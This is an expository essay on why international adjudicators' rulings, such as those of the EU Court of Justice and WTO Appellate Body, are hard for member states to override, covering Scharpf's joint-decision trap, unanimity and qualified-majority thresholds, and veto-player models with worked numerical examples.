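# Why Adjudicators' Rulings Are Hard to Reverse: Joint-Decision Traps, Unanimity Thresholds and AI-Enforced Agreements

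## Interpreting, amending and overriding an agreement

States that sign a treaty often appoint an adjudicator to settle disagreements about what it means. An adjudicator is the court, tribunal, panel or, potentially, AI system that decides what an agreement requires in a given case. Its reading of the terms is an interpretation. An amendment changes the terms, and only the members of the agreement can make one. A few judges can settle an interpretation by majority vote, but members who dislike it may be unable to undo it unless all or nearly all members agree. The main examples of such adjudicators are the Court of Justice of the European Union (EU) and the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes.

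### Why members leave gaps and appoint an adjudicator

No treaty covers every case that will arise under it. In *Trade agreements as incomplete contracts*, the economist Giovanni Maggi calls even the WTO's rules, the most elaborate trade agreement, a "vastly incomplete contract". The rules' limits on governments mostly stay the same when circumstances change, and the rules leave out many policies that affect trade.

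Some of this incompleteness is deliberate. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, in *Bounded Discretion in International Judicial Lawmaking* (2005), points out that negotiating detail takes time and money, which may not be worth spending on an unlikely event. Some legal questions are also easier to answer with the facts of a real dispute at hand. Vagueness also lets each government tell its own public that the text means what that public wants to hear, and lets a government that does not know which side of a future dispute it will be on keep both arguments open.

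An adjudicator lets members leave details for later without having to renegotiate at every disagreement. Ginsburg argues that adjudicators help states coordinate. Two states may prefer different borders, yet both may prefer any settled border to a conflict. A ruling picks one border, and each state can then expect the other to act on it. This can work even if nobody can punish a state that ignores the ruling. But judges have preferences of their own. On Ginsburg's account, states will appoint an adjudicator when they expect the gains from coordination to exceed the losses from rulings that depart from their wishes. They make this judgment about all future rulings together, so a member can regret a particular ruling even if accepting the court was reasonable.

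The gaps that adjudicators fill in an agreement can be wide. Judges at the tribunal that the UN Security Council created for crimes in the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether a journalist could refuse to testify. They found no answer in the tribunal's statute or rules of evidence, so they made a rule. Investment treaties commonly promise foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment". According to *Beyond Dispute*, a study of international courts as lawmakers, that phrase was vague at first, and arbitrators' decisions gave it substance.

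### How one ruling comes to govern later cases

Under the statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, each decision binds only the parties, and only in that case. In practice, a decision can also influence later cases. Ginsburg finds that the ICJ cited its own earlier decisions in 26 percent of cases between 1948 and 2002, and those of its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, in 22 percent. He acknowledges that citing a decision is not the same as following it. But in the 1993 Jan Mayen case, on the sea boundary between Greenland and a Norwegian island, the court declared a rule to be customary law based on one earlier ruling, without examining what states actually did.

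Courts have ordinary reasons to follow their past rulings. A court that alternated between two rules in similar cases would look arbitrary. Lawyers build their arguments on past decisions and want rulings to be predictable. States also adjust their conduct to a ruling, so departing from it later can harm them too.

In *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?* (1998), the political scientist Karen Alter describes how the EU court established principles in cases where little was at stake. In *Costa*, decided in 1964, the judges declared that European law prevails over conflicting national law, but found that the Italian electricity law in question did not breach European law. Italy had no adverse result to protest or overturn, and the court could rely on the principle in later cases.

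Her account of the *Lütticke* decision of 1966 shows that a government can defeat the claims that follow from an interpretation without reversing the interpretation itself. The decision led to hundreds of thousands of claims for refunds of a German tax. The finance ministry told customs officials and tax courts to ignore the decision, but the lower tax courts refused. Government lawyers then persuaded the European judges that a different article of the treaty applied, under which individuals could not sue. The claims failed, but the court's reading of the original article stood, and litigants later used it against Germany and other members.

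### Three ways to undo an interpretation

The adjudicator can reverse its own ruling. Members have no vote on this, although they can argue for a reversal in later cases. Alter thinks judges are reluctant to reverse themselves because frequent reversals would damage the appearance of neutrality that acceptance of their decisions depends on.

The members can also leave the treaty unchanged and either adopt a binding interpretation themselves or pass new legislation. Article IX:2 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* gives the members, meeting as a body, exclusive authority to adopt interpretations by a three-fourths majority, provided they do not use it to undermine the rules on amendment. EU members can rewrite a regulation or directive after a ruling on it, by unanimity or a qualified majority depending on the measure. They cannot use legislation to override a ruling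 that rests on the EU treaties themselves, because legislation ranks below the treaties.

Where a treaty has no such procedure, the general law of treaties applies. Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account a later agreement between the parties about its meaning. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains how this works in conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). Such an agreement may narrow or widen the range of possible readings. It requires a common understanding that the parties know of and accept, so a party can prevent it by openly rejecting the proposed reading. The duty to take such an agreement into account is also, on its wording, weaker than a duty to follow it.

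Finally, the members can amend the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, this takes an agreement between the parties, and an amendment to a multilateral treaty does not bind a party that stays out of it. Many treaties set their own thresholds. An amendment to most provisions of the WTO agreement takes effect once two-thirds of the members accept it, but if it alters members' rights and obligations, it binds only those that accept it. A few provisions, including the articles on decision-making and amendment, can change only if every member accepts. According to Alter, every government must agree to an EU treaty amendment and every national parliament must ratify it.

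States sometimes undo a ruling by treaty. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute an officer of a French ship that had struck a Turkish vessel on the high seas. States rejected that rule 31 years later, in a 1958 convention.

An override is a collective decision by the members that replaces or cancels an adjudicator's interpretation. Binding interpretations, corrective legislation and amendments can all be overrides. A court's reversal of its own interpretation is not an override, because the members do not make it. The override threshold is the number or share of members who must consent to an override. It can vary within one agreement, depending on the procedure and the provision at issue.

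### Decision rules

A hypothetical agreement shows how much the threshold matters. Five states around a lake agree to treat "industrial discharge" before it reaches the water. They appoint three judges, who decide by majority, and require all five states to approve any change to the agreement. Four of the states later build fish farms. The fifth, which has none and takes its drinking water from the lake, brings a case, and two of the three judges hold that fish-farm waste is industrial discharge. The four now face high treatment costs and want to exclude fish farms from the rule.

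| Decision rule | What it requires | Result in the lake agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | More than half of the members in favour | Three votes are enough, so the four can override |
| Qualified majority | A larger share, sometimes with a second condition such as population | At four-fifths, the four can just override |
| Unanimity | Every member's agreement | The fifth state can block by withholding its agreement |
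| Consensus | No formal objection from any member present | The fifth state can block, but must attend and object |
| Negative consensus | A ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it | The fifth state would have to vote against its own victory |

Under the agreement as the five states wrote it, two judges were enough to extend the rule to fish farms, but all five governments must agree to reverse that extension. Before the ruling, the fifth state would have needed the other four's consent to write fish farms into the text, whereas now the four need its consent to take them out. The EU has a similar asymmetry, since its court's judges decide by simple majority while member states can change the treaties only unanimously.

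A narrow ruling would be just as well protected. If two judges had held that fish-farm waste was *not* industrial discharge, the fifth state would have needed the consent of four fish-farming neighbours to change that, and would have been no more likely to get it.

Real decision rules don't match the table exactly. According to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?* (2026), a simple majority is 14 of the 27 member states. A qualified majority requires at least 55 percent of the states, or 15, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Unanimity gives every state a veto, but an abstention does not prevent a decision, so the Council's version is closer to consensus as defined above. By contrast, an amendment to the WTO agreement that requires acceptance by all members fails if one of them never accepts it.

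The WTO makes most of its decisions by consensus, although its founding agreement allows a vote when consensus fails. It adopts dispute rulings by negative consensus. Under consensus, a small group of the WTO's 166 members can hold up a much larger one. Van den Bossche, in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, reports that in February 2025 a few members, including South Africa and Türkiye, blocked a request by 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's rules. *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) adds that some members are better able than others to maintain a veto, a difference that a count of formal vetoes would not show.

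An agreement may also make its own decision threshold hard to change. The South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) notes that WTO members cannot alter the consensus standard through rules of procedure, because the standard is part of the founding agreement. It is in Article IX, one of the provisions that can be amended only if every member accepts the change.

### Why the ruling stands

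Writers on international courts often describe rulings like the one on fish farms as expansive, meaning that they read a treaty more broadly than some members believe they accepted. An expansive reading can still be legally correct. The Vienna Convention directs interpreters to the ordinary meaning of the terms in the light of the treaty's object and purpose, and the lake judges may well have been right that a clean-water treaty should cover fish-farm waste. The surprise of four governments is evidence of what they expected when they signed, not of whether the judges misread the treaty.

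The claim about such rulings can be set out as a short argument:

1. Once the adjudicator has ruled, the ruling is the new status quo. It continues to apply if the members fail to agree on anything else (this is the default condition).
2. An override needs the consent of all, or nearly all, members.
3. At least one member whose consent is necessary gains from the ruling, and prefers it to whatever the others would put in its place.
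4. So the ruling stands.

The conclusion concerns formal override only. A government might still disobey the ruling, or leave the agreement.

Each premise could be false in a particular case. The first fails if members can ignore a ruling without consequences, or if the adjudicator does not use its past decisions to guide later ones. The second can mostly be checked by reading the treaty, although members may follow a stricter rule in practice, as when they insist on consensus even though they could vote. The third is the hardest to check, because governments have reasons to conceal what they want. It can also stop being true. In the lake example, the four states might get the fifth's consent by paying for a new water-treatment plant.

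If the third premise is false, a ruling may survive simply because nobody objects to it much. Alter quotes the political scientist Geoffrey Garrett as arguing that if governments have neither changed nor evaded the European legal system, the system must further their interests. She calls this a tautology, and thinks it equally plausible that governments disagreed with the court but could not agree to reverse its rulings. She has some evidence of disagreement, since government lawyers had argued against the interpretations that the court later adopted. According to Michel Debré, a former French prime minister, President de Gaulle also asked in 1968 for a revision of the court's powers, but the other members were unwilling to renegotiate the treaty. This evidence shows that some governments objected, but not that most did.

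Ginsburg argues instead that states can overrule and discipline international tribunals, so their preferences constrain what judges decide. On this view, a ruling may stand because the judges chose one that enough members would tolerate. A ruling that nobody has reversed is consistent with all three accounts. Better evidence comes from members' attempts to reverse rulings, and from comparing rulings that members could override by majority with those they could override only unanimously.

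## Scharpf's joint-decision trap and the protection it gives to courts

Governments sometimes keep a common policy for years even though most of them criticise it. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf explained how this can happen. He wanted to know why the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had neither become a federal state nor fallen apart. He attributed this to joint decision-making by its member governments, a pattern he had already studied in West Germany. He later extended the argument to courts, whose judges can issue rulings on their own that governments can reverse only by acting together.

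### The German joint tasks of 1969

The governments of West Germany's states, the Länder, sat in the Bundesrat, the second chamber of parliament. All important federal laws needed a majority there as well as in the elected Bundestag. Unlike American senators, who represent the voters of their states, Bundesrat members acted for state governments, which also wanted to protect their own powers and revenue.

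In 1969 a constitutional reform tied the two levels more closely together. Many people thought the Länder were too small or too poor to build enough universities and hospitals, and that they were wasting money by outbidding each other with subsidies for new factories. Under the reform, the federal government and all the Länder would jointly plan and finance university construction, regional industrial policy and the modernisation of farming. Federal money would also support Länder investment in housing, urban transport and hospitals, and the two levels could agree to plan education together.

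The joint programmes' share of federal spending rose from 6.8 percent in 1970 to 11.2 percent in 1977, but the money was hard to move to where it was needed. After the recession of 1974, unemployment in some old industrial regions became much worse than in many of the rural areas that received regional aid. The Länder could not agree to redistribute the funds, so the federal government had to pay for extra programmes on top of the old ones. In the hospital programme, each Land had a share of federal money based on its population and did not want to forfeit it, so investment rose even in places that already had enough hospitals.

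Joint planning in education went even worse. The plan needed the consent of nine of the eleven Länder prime ministers, who disagreed about what schools were for. Officials produced weaker and weaker drafts until the governments gave up in 1982. Ministries in other fields took this as a warning. They sought nearly unanimous agreement even where the law required only a majority, and Länder that would have gained by voting with the federal government held back until almost all the others were ready to agree.

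Scharpf and his colleagues had studied these programmes in detail, and he admits that their work may have added to the programmes' bad reputation. He relies on a set of cases and does not compare them with similar programmes in a unitary state, where ministers can also build too many hospitals. The cases are therefore better evidence of how joint decisions went wrong than of whether another system would have done better.

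### Two conditions and a changing default

Scharpf traces the poor results to two conditions. Central decisions depend directly on the agreement of the member governments, and that agreement must be unanimous or nearly so. The European Community met both. National ministers took its main decisions in the Council, and each government could veto a measure that affected its vital interests. The Community depended more on its members than the German federal government did, because it had no government with voters of its own and no power to tax.

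The first condition tends to lead to the second. When a few governments negotiate rules that will bind them all, each knows that it could be in the minority in a later vote. A cautious government may therefore prefer unanimity even when it would win today's vote. Scharpf expects this to happen less in very large groups, where unanimous agreement takes too much effort, or where the centre can make separate deals with individual members.

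Unanimity is well regarded in economic theory because a change that everyone accepts should leave nobody worse off. Scharpf, drawing on a 1984 manuscript by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, points out that this argument depends on what happens when there is no agreement. Theorists had usually assumed that there would then be no common rule and everyone would remain free to act alone. That is true when states are deciding whether to found a system. Once the system is running and members cannot easily leave, the existing common rule stays in force if they fail to agree.

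The difference is easy to write down. Let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be the value that member *i* places on outcome *x*.

- At the founding, the members can adopt a common rule *r* only if *u*ᵢ(*r*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(acting alone) for every member.
- Later, they can replace *r* with a new rule *s* only if *u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*r*) for every member.

The second condition does not depend on the value of acting alone. Even if circumstances change so that most members would be better off without any common rule, *r* will stand if one member prefers it to every proposed replacement. Members may even lose their freedom to act in areas where they have never agreed on a common policy. For example, the law of a system meant to create a single market may forbid national measures before a common measure exists to replace them.

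### The farm policy

The Community's common agricultural policy was Scharpf's main European example. During the negotiations, France had productive farms and low food prices, and wanted to sell to its neighbours. Germany had higher prices and feared for its farmers. Their compromise opened the common market to French producers but kept prices close to the German level. Levies raised the price of imports, and a Community fund bought unsold produce at a guaranteed minimum price. Germany accepted the cost partly because it expected to sell more industrial goods in the common market.

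The guaranteed prices were far above costs on the more productive farms, so farmers grew much more than people bought. By 1976 the fund needed more than 6 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in subsidies. By 1984 it needed 16.5 billion, about 65 percent of everything the Community spent. Small farmers in poor areas still had low incomes. Britain and Germany, the two large net contributors, wanted to limit the spending, but the price guarantees continued as long as the governments disagreed.

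The critics got a chance to change the farm policy in 1984, when the Community was running out of money. It needed a larger share of the members' value added tax, and every government had to approve the increase. For once, failure to agree threatened the farm policy. Britain's threats to leave added to the pressure. The governments introduced milk quotas and moved to reduce the border payments that had kept farm prices different between countries. Germany then compensated its farmers with national subsidies, which the common policy was supposed to have replaced.

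Germany complicates the example because it had itself insisted on high prices, and Scharpf accepts that its early support for the policy had nothing to do with the decision rule. The rule better explains why the policy was so hard to correct after its costs became clear. The events of 1984 also suggest that a court's ruling may be safer in one respect than a spending programme. A ruling on what a treaty means does not usually need new money from the members, so its critics cannot wait for the funds to run out.

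### Why the system does not reform itself

Scharpf uses the word "trap" in a second sense to explain why members keep a decision rule that causes them trouble. Joint-decision systems block their own reform. He calls the arrangement a "local optimum" for the participants who have the power to change it. Each expects to be worse off after a modest move towards either stronger central government or independence. A much larger reform might serve them all better, but many would have to accept losses first.

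Scharpf took an example from German politics in the 1970s. The federal government faced unemployment and inflation, and needed the Länder to act quickly. Fighting them over their veto might have blocked every urgent measure, for an uncertain reward years later. The Länder never refused outright. They compromised on policy and gained money and influence in return. The federal share of public revenue fell from 53 percent in 1970 to 48 percent in 1983. Each bargain made sense for the federal government at the time, but together they made the system harder for it to change.

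In the Community, even governments that wanted more common policies were reluctant to give up their vetoes. Those that were sceptical of integration would rather accept a policy they disliked than lose control over future ones. Lobbyists, specialised ministries and countries that received more from the budget than they paid in also consistently supported the arrangement. Germany paid in more than it received, but everyone knew how much it valued the common market, so it could not credibly threaten to leave.

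Scharpf thought such a system might change if an outside shock dislodged it, or if it performed so badly that important members no longer preferred it to the alternatives. But he thought it could not gradually turn itself into a better system.

### Where the argument does not apply

The trap arises only among members who have to keep dealing with each other and cannot easily leave. Scharpf therefore excludes one-off decisions and associations that are easy to quit. He also excludes relationships in which participants are expected to pursue only their own interests, such as wage bargaining between employers and unions. These participants may fail to achieve some common gain, but they are where they want to be. He includes the legalised squatters' communes of West Berlin, whose members had put so much work into rebuilding their houses that they could not easily walk away.

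Leaving a system can hurt some members more than others. According to Scharpf, Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won significant changes in Community policy by raising the possibility that their countries would leave. The same threat would have been less effective from a country that plainly depended on the common market.

Members can also escape the trap by negotiating differently. In what Scharpf calls bargaining, each government compares a proposal with what it already has and refuses to accept less. In problem solving, governments look for the best way to reach a common goal, and either accept some sacrifice or settle separately who will bear the burden. This approach requires trust or a strong sense of shared danger. Scharpf mentions Austria and Finland, where people remembered violent internal conflict. He expects governments without such a bond to return to bargaining when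 they begin to doubt that the burden is shared fairly.

Members can still agree on a change if those who gain from it compensate those who lose, as with the water-treatment plant in the lake example. But Scharpf notes that compensation often fails when a loss concerns sovereignty or when nobody can estimate its size. Both problems are likely when members try to reverse a court's interpretation. A member that benefits from the interpretation does not know how many future cases it will govern, so the member may be unable to judge how much compensation would be enough to give it up.

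### Courts act outside the trap

In 1988 Scharpf remarked in passing that Community law had become as effective as the law of a federal state, but his model did not include judges. He added them in later essays, including *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited* (2006). A court can decide a case without the governments' agreement, so the trap does not constrain it. The trap instead protects the court, because the governments must agree with each other to correct its rulings.

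| Action | Whose consent it needs | Does the trap obstruct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt a common rule | All or nearly all governments | Yes |
| The court interprets the rule | A majority of the judges | No |
| Governments correct the interpretation | All or nearly all governments | Yes |

In *Community and Autonomy*, a collection of his essays, Scharpf (2010) describes a "non-political" mode of European policy-making, in which the Court of Justice and the European Central Bank can act within their powers without asking the national governments. So can the European Commission, the EU's executive, when it enforces competition law. He contrasts this with judicial law-making inside a country, where a parliamentary majority can usually correct a court that misreads a statute, and a larger majority can generally correct a constitutional ruling. Correcting the EU court's reading of a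 treaty requires an amendment that every member state ratifies.

In the 1988 model, the policy that persisted had once been acceptable to every government, because all of them had to consent at the founding. The farm policy, for example, began as a deal between France and Germany. A court's interpretation needs no such consent, so judges can give a treaty a meaning that no government would have proposed. The default condition then protects that meaning as firmly as it protects the original bargain.

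The arrangement also favours what Scharpf calls "negative integration", which removes national obstacles to trade, over "positive integration", which creates common European rules. A court can strike down a national safety standard as an obstacle to trade, but replacing it with a full European standard takes legislation. By the end of the 1970s, the Court of Justice was already disallowing national standards while governments were failing to agree on common ones in the Council. A government that regretted losing its standard then needed the others' support for a new common rule.

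### The effort of finding an agreement

Even if a correction acceptable to everyone exists, somebody has to find it. In 1988 Scharpf thought the effort of negotiating would matter little in the Community, because it had few members and their interests were well known. A simple count suggests that this effort can grow quickly as members join. Suppose that *N* governments negotiate without a central proposer and that each has *a* separate concerns. Every government has to compare each of its own concerns with each concern of every other government, which takes *N*(*N* − 1)*a*² comparisons. If one central body drafts the proposal, it only has to check the draft against each government's concerns, which takes *N* · *a* checks.

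With ten concerns per government, the Community of twelve members and the later Union of 27 compare as follows.

| Members | Governments negotiating among themselves | One central proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 × 11 × 10² = 13,200 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| 27 | 27 × 26 × 10² = 70,200 | 27 × 10 = 270 |

Enlargement from 12 to 27 members multiplies the work by 5.3 without a central proposer and by 2.25 with one. The absolute figures are only a rough guide, because governments with similar interests negotiate as a group and many of their concerns are unrelated. The difference in growth is more informative, since the work rises roughly with the square of the membership without a central proposer and in proportion to the membership with one.

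In the EU, the Commission drafts legislation and can act as a central proposer. Scharpf's 1988 model gave it no such role, which helps explain why the Community agreed on more than he had expected. A good proposer can find a deal that the governments would have missed, but it cannot create one if a government whose consent is required prefers the existing rule to every alternative. Because European legislation ordinarily begins with a proposal from the Commission, a government that wants to correct the court's reading of a directive must first persuade the Commission, which may think the court was right.

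### What later events did to the theory

Scharpf wrote the first version of his article in 1983 and 1984. In February 1986 the member governments signed the Single European Act, which committed them to complete the internal market by the end of 1992 and provided for qualified-majority voting on many of the decisions involved. In the 1988 version, Scharpf doubted the Act would make much difference, because he expected governments to keep protecting each other's vetoes. A surge of market-opening legislation followed. In 2010 he wrote that, to his shame, he had not anticipated it.

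The Act is particularly hard to reconcile with the local-optimum argument, because governments that each had a veto agreed unanimously to give it up in some areas. Scharpf had thought joint-decision systems could not manage this kind of partial reform. Some of the governments may not have realised how much they were giving up. Martinsen and Falkner (2011), in *Social Policy*, describe a provision that allowed majority voting on workers' health and safety. Thatcher considered it too technical to matter. Other governments later used it to pass broader directives on working conditions, including limits on working time, and Britain could not veto them.

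Scharpf replies that a qualified majority still requires very broad agreement, so most European legislation remains a form of joint decision. This is reasonable, but it weakens the prediction, because a dissatisfied government that could block a change alone under unanimity needs allies under a qualified majority. He also came to expect different results in different fields. Governments have a common interest in harmonising product standards, because differing standards obstruct trade. They have less reason to agree on rules for how firms make their products, since countries with cheaper, looser rules would lose an advantage.

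*The EU's Decision Traps* (Falkner 2011), an edited volume in which specialists examined nine policy areas, is the broadest test. They found that governments regularly escaped the trap by granting opt-outs, dividing a contested proposal into smaller parts or moving a decision to another forum. In social policy, Martinsen and Falkner count about 80 binding European norms in 2009, far more than one would expect if deadlock were normal. Some exits were narrow, however. European employers and unions gained the right to negotiate agreements that the Council could turn into law, but in almost twenty years only three agreements covering all industries became directives.

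*The EU's Decision Traps* provides less evidence about how often governments escape. Leiren points out in a review that, with few exceptions, its chapters cover only cases in which an exit occurred, and that most do not consider other explanations. According to the bookseller Akademika's summary, the contributors also concluded that exits are often unavailable when a problem is urgent, because most exits are outside politicians' immediate control.

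Of the exits from the joint-decision trap that the volume describes, the court is the most important for adjudicators. Leiren describes decisions that the court or the Commission imposes on governments as the strongest and most efficient way out. Such a ruling ends a deadlock over European policy, but governments that oppose it face a new deadlock when they try to reverse it, which Martinsen and Falkner call a "court-decision trap". Their evidence therefore counts against Scharpf's prediction of weak European policy but supports his later claim about judges.

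In his own chapter of the volume, *The JDT Model*, Scharpf kept the original model with modifications. Leiren reports that he added the court and the Commission as actors with strategies of their own. He also admitted that one cannot reliably infer what governments want from their economic and institutional interests. Any claim that a ruling survives against the members' wishes therefore needs evidence of whether governments would vote to change it and what they would accept instead, not only evidence that it costs them money.

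Scharpf's prediction of general stagnation has not held up, and his claim that such systems cannot reform themselves gradually looks too strong. His argument that existing policy stays in place when members cannot agree holds up better. Members have mostly escaped the trap by lowering the voting threshold, making a proposal more acceptable, or letting some body act without the governments. If overriding a ruling still requires every member's consent, a member that prefers the ruling to any available replacement can keep it in place. A qualified-majority rule protects the ruling less. How much less depends on how members' preferences are distributed, and working it out requires a voting model.

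## How the override threshold determines which rulings stand

Suppose a court reads a treaty more broadly than most members want. Whether they can narrow the reading depends on how many votes they need and on what each of them would accept instead. In a simple voting model that combines these two factors, every possible reading lies on a line from narrowest to broadest. Each member has a favourite point on that line and prefers whichever of two readings is closer to it.

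### Where the model comes from

The model builds on the idea of a "veto player", a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) used it to compare presidential and parliamentary governments, which scholars had tended to discuss separately. Every member of an agreement is a veto player under unanimity, but no single member is one under majority rule, because the others can outvote it. Ferejohn and Weingast's *A positive theory of statutory interpretation* (1992) applied similar reasoning to courts, whose reading of a statute stands unless legislators can agree on a new one.

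The version most relevant here is in Tsebelis and Garrett's *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (2001). They place seven governments on a line from less to more European integration. The court first interprets a law, and the governments can then replace its interpretation if enough of them agree. Tsebelis and Garrett assume that everyone knows what everyone else wants and that legislating takes little effort. The judges prefer to avoid an override because it would damage their reputation for impartiality.

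If the governments need unanimity, they cannot overturn any interpretation between the positions of governments 1 and 7. If they need five votes out of seven, they can overturn any interpretation except those between the positions of governments 3 and 5. If they need four votes, the only interpretation they cannot overturn is the position of government 4, the one in the middle. Tsebelis and Garrett chose five-sevenths because it was close to the EU's qualified majority at the time, 62 of 87 weighted votes.

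### The irreversible range

The same reasoning works for any number of members. Let there be *n* of them, and write *x*(1) for the narrowest of their favourite readings, *x*(2) for the next narrowest, and so on up to *x*(*n*). An override needs *q* votes, where *q* is more than half of *n*. The irreversible range is the set of rulings that no coalition large enough to override would agree to move. It runs

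from *x*(*n* − *q* + 1) to *x*(*q*).

A ruling inside this range stands because at least *n* − *q* + 1 members would refuse to make it narrower and at least *n* − *q* + 1 would refuse to make it broader, so no change can win more than *q* − 1 votes. If a ruling is broader than *x*(*q*), the *q* members with the narrowest preferences would all gain by moving it down to *x*(*q*). Likewise, if a ruling is narrower than *x*(*n* − *q* + 1), the *q* members with the broadest preferences would all gain by moving it up to *x*(*n* − *q* + 1).

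Political scientists call this set the "core". Raising the threshold by one vote moves each end of the range outwards to the next member's position. That may protect many more rulings or hardly any, depending on how far away the next member is.

### Seven states and a ruling at 60

Suppose a pollution treaty could be read to cover anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of a region's factories. The seven states that signed it would prefer it to cover 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 percent, respectively. They originally settled on 30 percent, but a court then rules that the treaty covers 60 percent.

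Five of the seven states want something narrower than 60, and four would rather go back to 30 than live with the ruling.

| Votes needed to override | Irreversible range | What can happen to the ruling at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (unanimity) | 10 to 90 | It stands |
| 6 | 20 to 60 | It stands |
| 5 | 30 to 50 | The states can cut it back, but not as far as 40 |
| 4 (simple majority) | 40 only | The states can return to 30 |

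Under the first two rules, the states at 60 and 90 can together keep the ruling in place. Neither will accept a narrower one, so only five states would vote to narrow it, and the treaty requires six or seven.

With a five-vote rule, the other five states can change the ruling without those two, but only if all five agree. The state at 50 is the hardest to persuade. The ruling is 10 points from its favourite reading and the original bargain is 20 points away, so it prefers the ruling to a full return. It will vote only for a reading between 40 and 60. A cut to 45 would pass, but a proposal to restore 30 would get four votes and fail.

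A simple majority, the easiest threshold to meet, can restore the original bargain of 30 with the votes of the states at 10, 20, 30 and 40. But the states at 40, 50, 60 and 90 also form a majority, and all of them prefer 40 to 30, so the restored bargain would not last. Only 40 survives every challenge under this rule.

### How much freedom the adjudicator has

Judges who understand the override rule can choose a ruling that will survive it. They can adopt their preferred reading if it lies inside the irreversible range, and otherwise do best to rule at the nearest edge of that range. If the judges in the example wanted the treaty to cover every factory, they would rule at 90 under unanimity, at 60 if an override took six votes, at 50 if it took five and at 40 if it took four.

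The threshold can therefore affect a court's first ruling as well as what happens afterwards. If a court always stopped just short of a ruling that would be overridden, no overrides would occur, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the override power made no difference. Whether real judges behave this way is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

Tsebelis and Garrett use the model to explain why courts tend to be weak in countries such as Britain, where a simple majority in one chamber can change the law. They also expect the EU court to have more freedom when interpreting the treaties than when interpreting legislation that governments can change by qualified majority.

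Judges may have some choice over the threshold. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, notes that a court can sometimes choose to rest a ruling on the constitution, which is hard to amend, or on an ordinary law. He adds that a court that always chose the constitution might provoke politicians into reconsidering its role. He also attributes the US Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools to the difficulty Congress and the president have in agreeing on new laws. This example fits his argument poorly, because the court based that ruling on the Constitution, so an ordinary law could not have reversed it.

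A court can also move across the range in steps. Suppose overriding a ruling on the pollution treaty requires unanimity, so one state's refusal is enough to keep the ruling in place. The court expands the treaty's coverage from 30 to 45, then to 60, 75 and 90. After the first step, the states at 40, 50, 60 and 90 prefer the new reading to the original 30 and will refuse to go back. The states at 50, 60 and 90 will refuse after the second step, those at 60 and 90 after the third, and only the state at 90 after the fourth.

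The state at 50 gains from the first two steps, since it prefers both 45 and 60 to the original 30. Once the court reaches 75, this state would rather return to 30, but by then its support cannot bring about a reversal. When the court reaches 90, five of the seven states are worse off than they were under the original bargain. The state at 60 is as far from its favourite reading as it was at the start, and only the state at 90 has gained. The members could not have reversed the court at any stage.

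With a five-vote rule, the court could move from 30 to 50 in the same way, but no further. In the model, judges have no reason to move in steps, because a single jump to 90 would be just as safe under unanimity. In practice, they might do so because they are unsure where the range ends or fear that governments would ignore a more drastic ruling. A court that preferred narrow readings could likewise move the treaty down to 10.

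### Changes in what members want

The range moves when members' preferences change. If the state at 90 elects a government whose favourite reading is 50, and an override takes six votes, the upper end of the range drops from 60 to 50. Members can now lower the ruling at 60. Under unanimity the ruling is still safe, because the state at 60 still favours it.

In a 2025 chapter, *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, Tsebelis shows that even a large political shift may allow little constitutional change. In his example, five of seven legislators move to the right, three of them beyond the legislature's previous rightmost position, while the two furthest to the left do not move. If an amendment needs five votes, only a small part of the previously protected range becomes open to change. If it needs six, none of it does, because any change still needs the consent of at least one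 of the two who have not moved.

### Large memberships

The seven-state example assumes that everyone knows where each member stands. With a large membership, it can be more natural to ask how likely an objection is. Suppose each member has a 5 percent chance of opposing a particular reversal, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* members accept it is then 0.95 to the power of *n*.

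- With 27 members, as in the EU, it is 0.95²⁷, or about 25 percent.
- With 166 members, as in the WTO, it is 0.95¹⁶⁶, or about 0.02 percent, which is one chance in 5,000.

A three-fourths majority is far less sensitive to the number of members. With 166 members, it would fail only if at least 42 objected, and the expected number of objectors on these assumptions is about eight.

Governments with similar economies tend to like and dislike the same rulings, and allies often vote together. Unanimity is therefore easier to reach than it would be if members decided independently, as the calculation assumes. If the 166 members formed 20 blocs, each voting as one and each with a 5 percent chance of objecting, they would reach unanimity about 36 percent of the time. If they all voted as a single bloc, they would reach it 95 percent of the time.

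Opposed interests make unanimity harder to reach. A ruling that takes something from one member often gives it to another, which then has a reason to defend the ruling. The member that won the case therefore probably has more than a 5 percent chance of opposing a reversal. If its chance is 95 percent and the other 26 members of a 27-member body each have a 5 percent chance, a unanimous vote to reverse succeeds about 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent when all 27 have a 5 percent chance.

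A new member may not make reversal harder, although the calculation assumes that each one does. Tsebelis shows that an additional veto player makes no difference if its preferences lie between those of the existing ones, because it will accept any change that they all accept. He calls this "absorption". Twenty more states with favourite readings between 10 and 90 could join the pollution treaty without changing its irreversible range under unanimity. A larger membership makes reversal harder mainly because it is more likely to include a member with unusual preferences.

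### Payments and package deals

Even unanimity may not protect a ruling if the members can pay each other as well as vote on it. Suppose every state in the pollution example values a one-point move towards its favourite reading at €1 million. A cut from 60 to 40 would be worth €20 million to each of the four states with the narrowest preferences. The states at 60 and 90 would each lose €20 million, and the state at 50 would be no better or worse off. The four winners could pay the two losers €40 million in total and still keep €40 million between them.

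If such payments were free and easy to arrange, the seven states would end up at 40 under any of the thresholds, because no other reading gives them a higher total value. The threshold would then affect only who had to be paid and how much.

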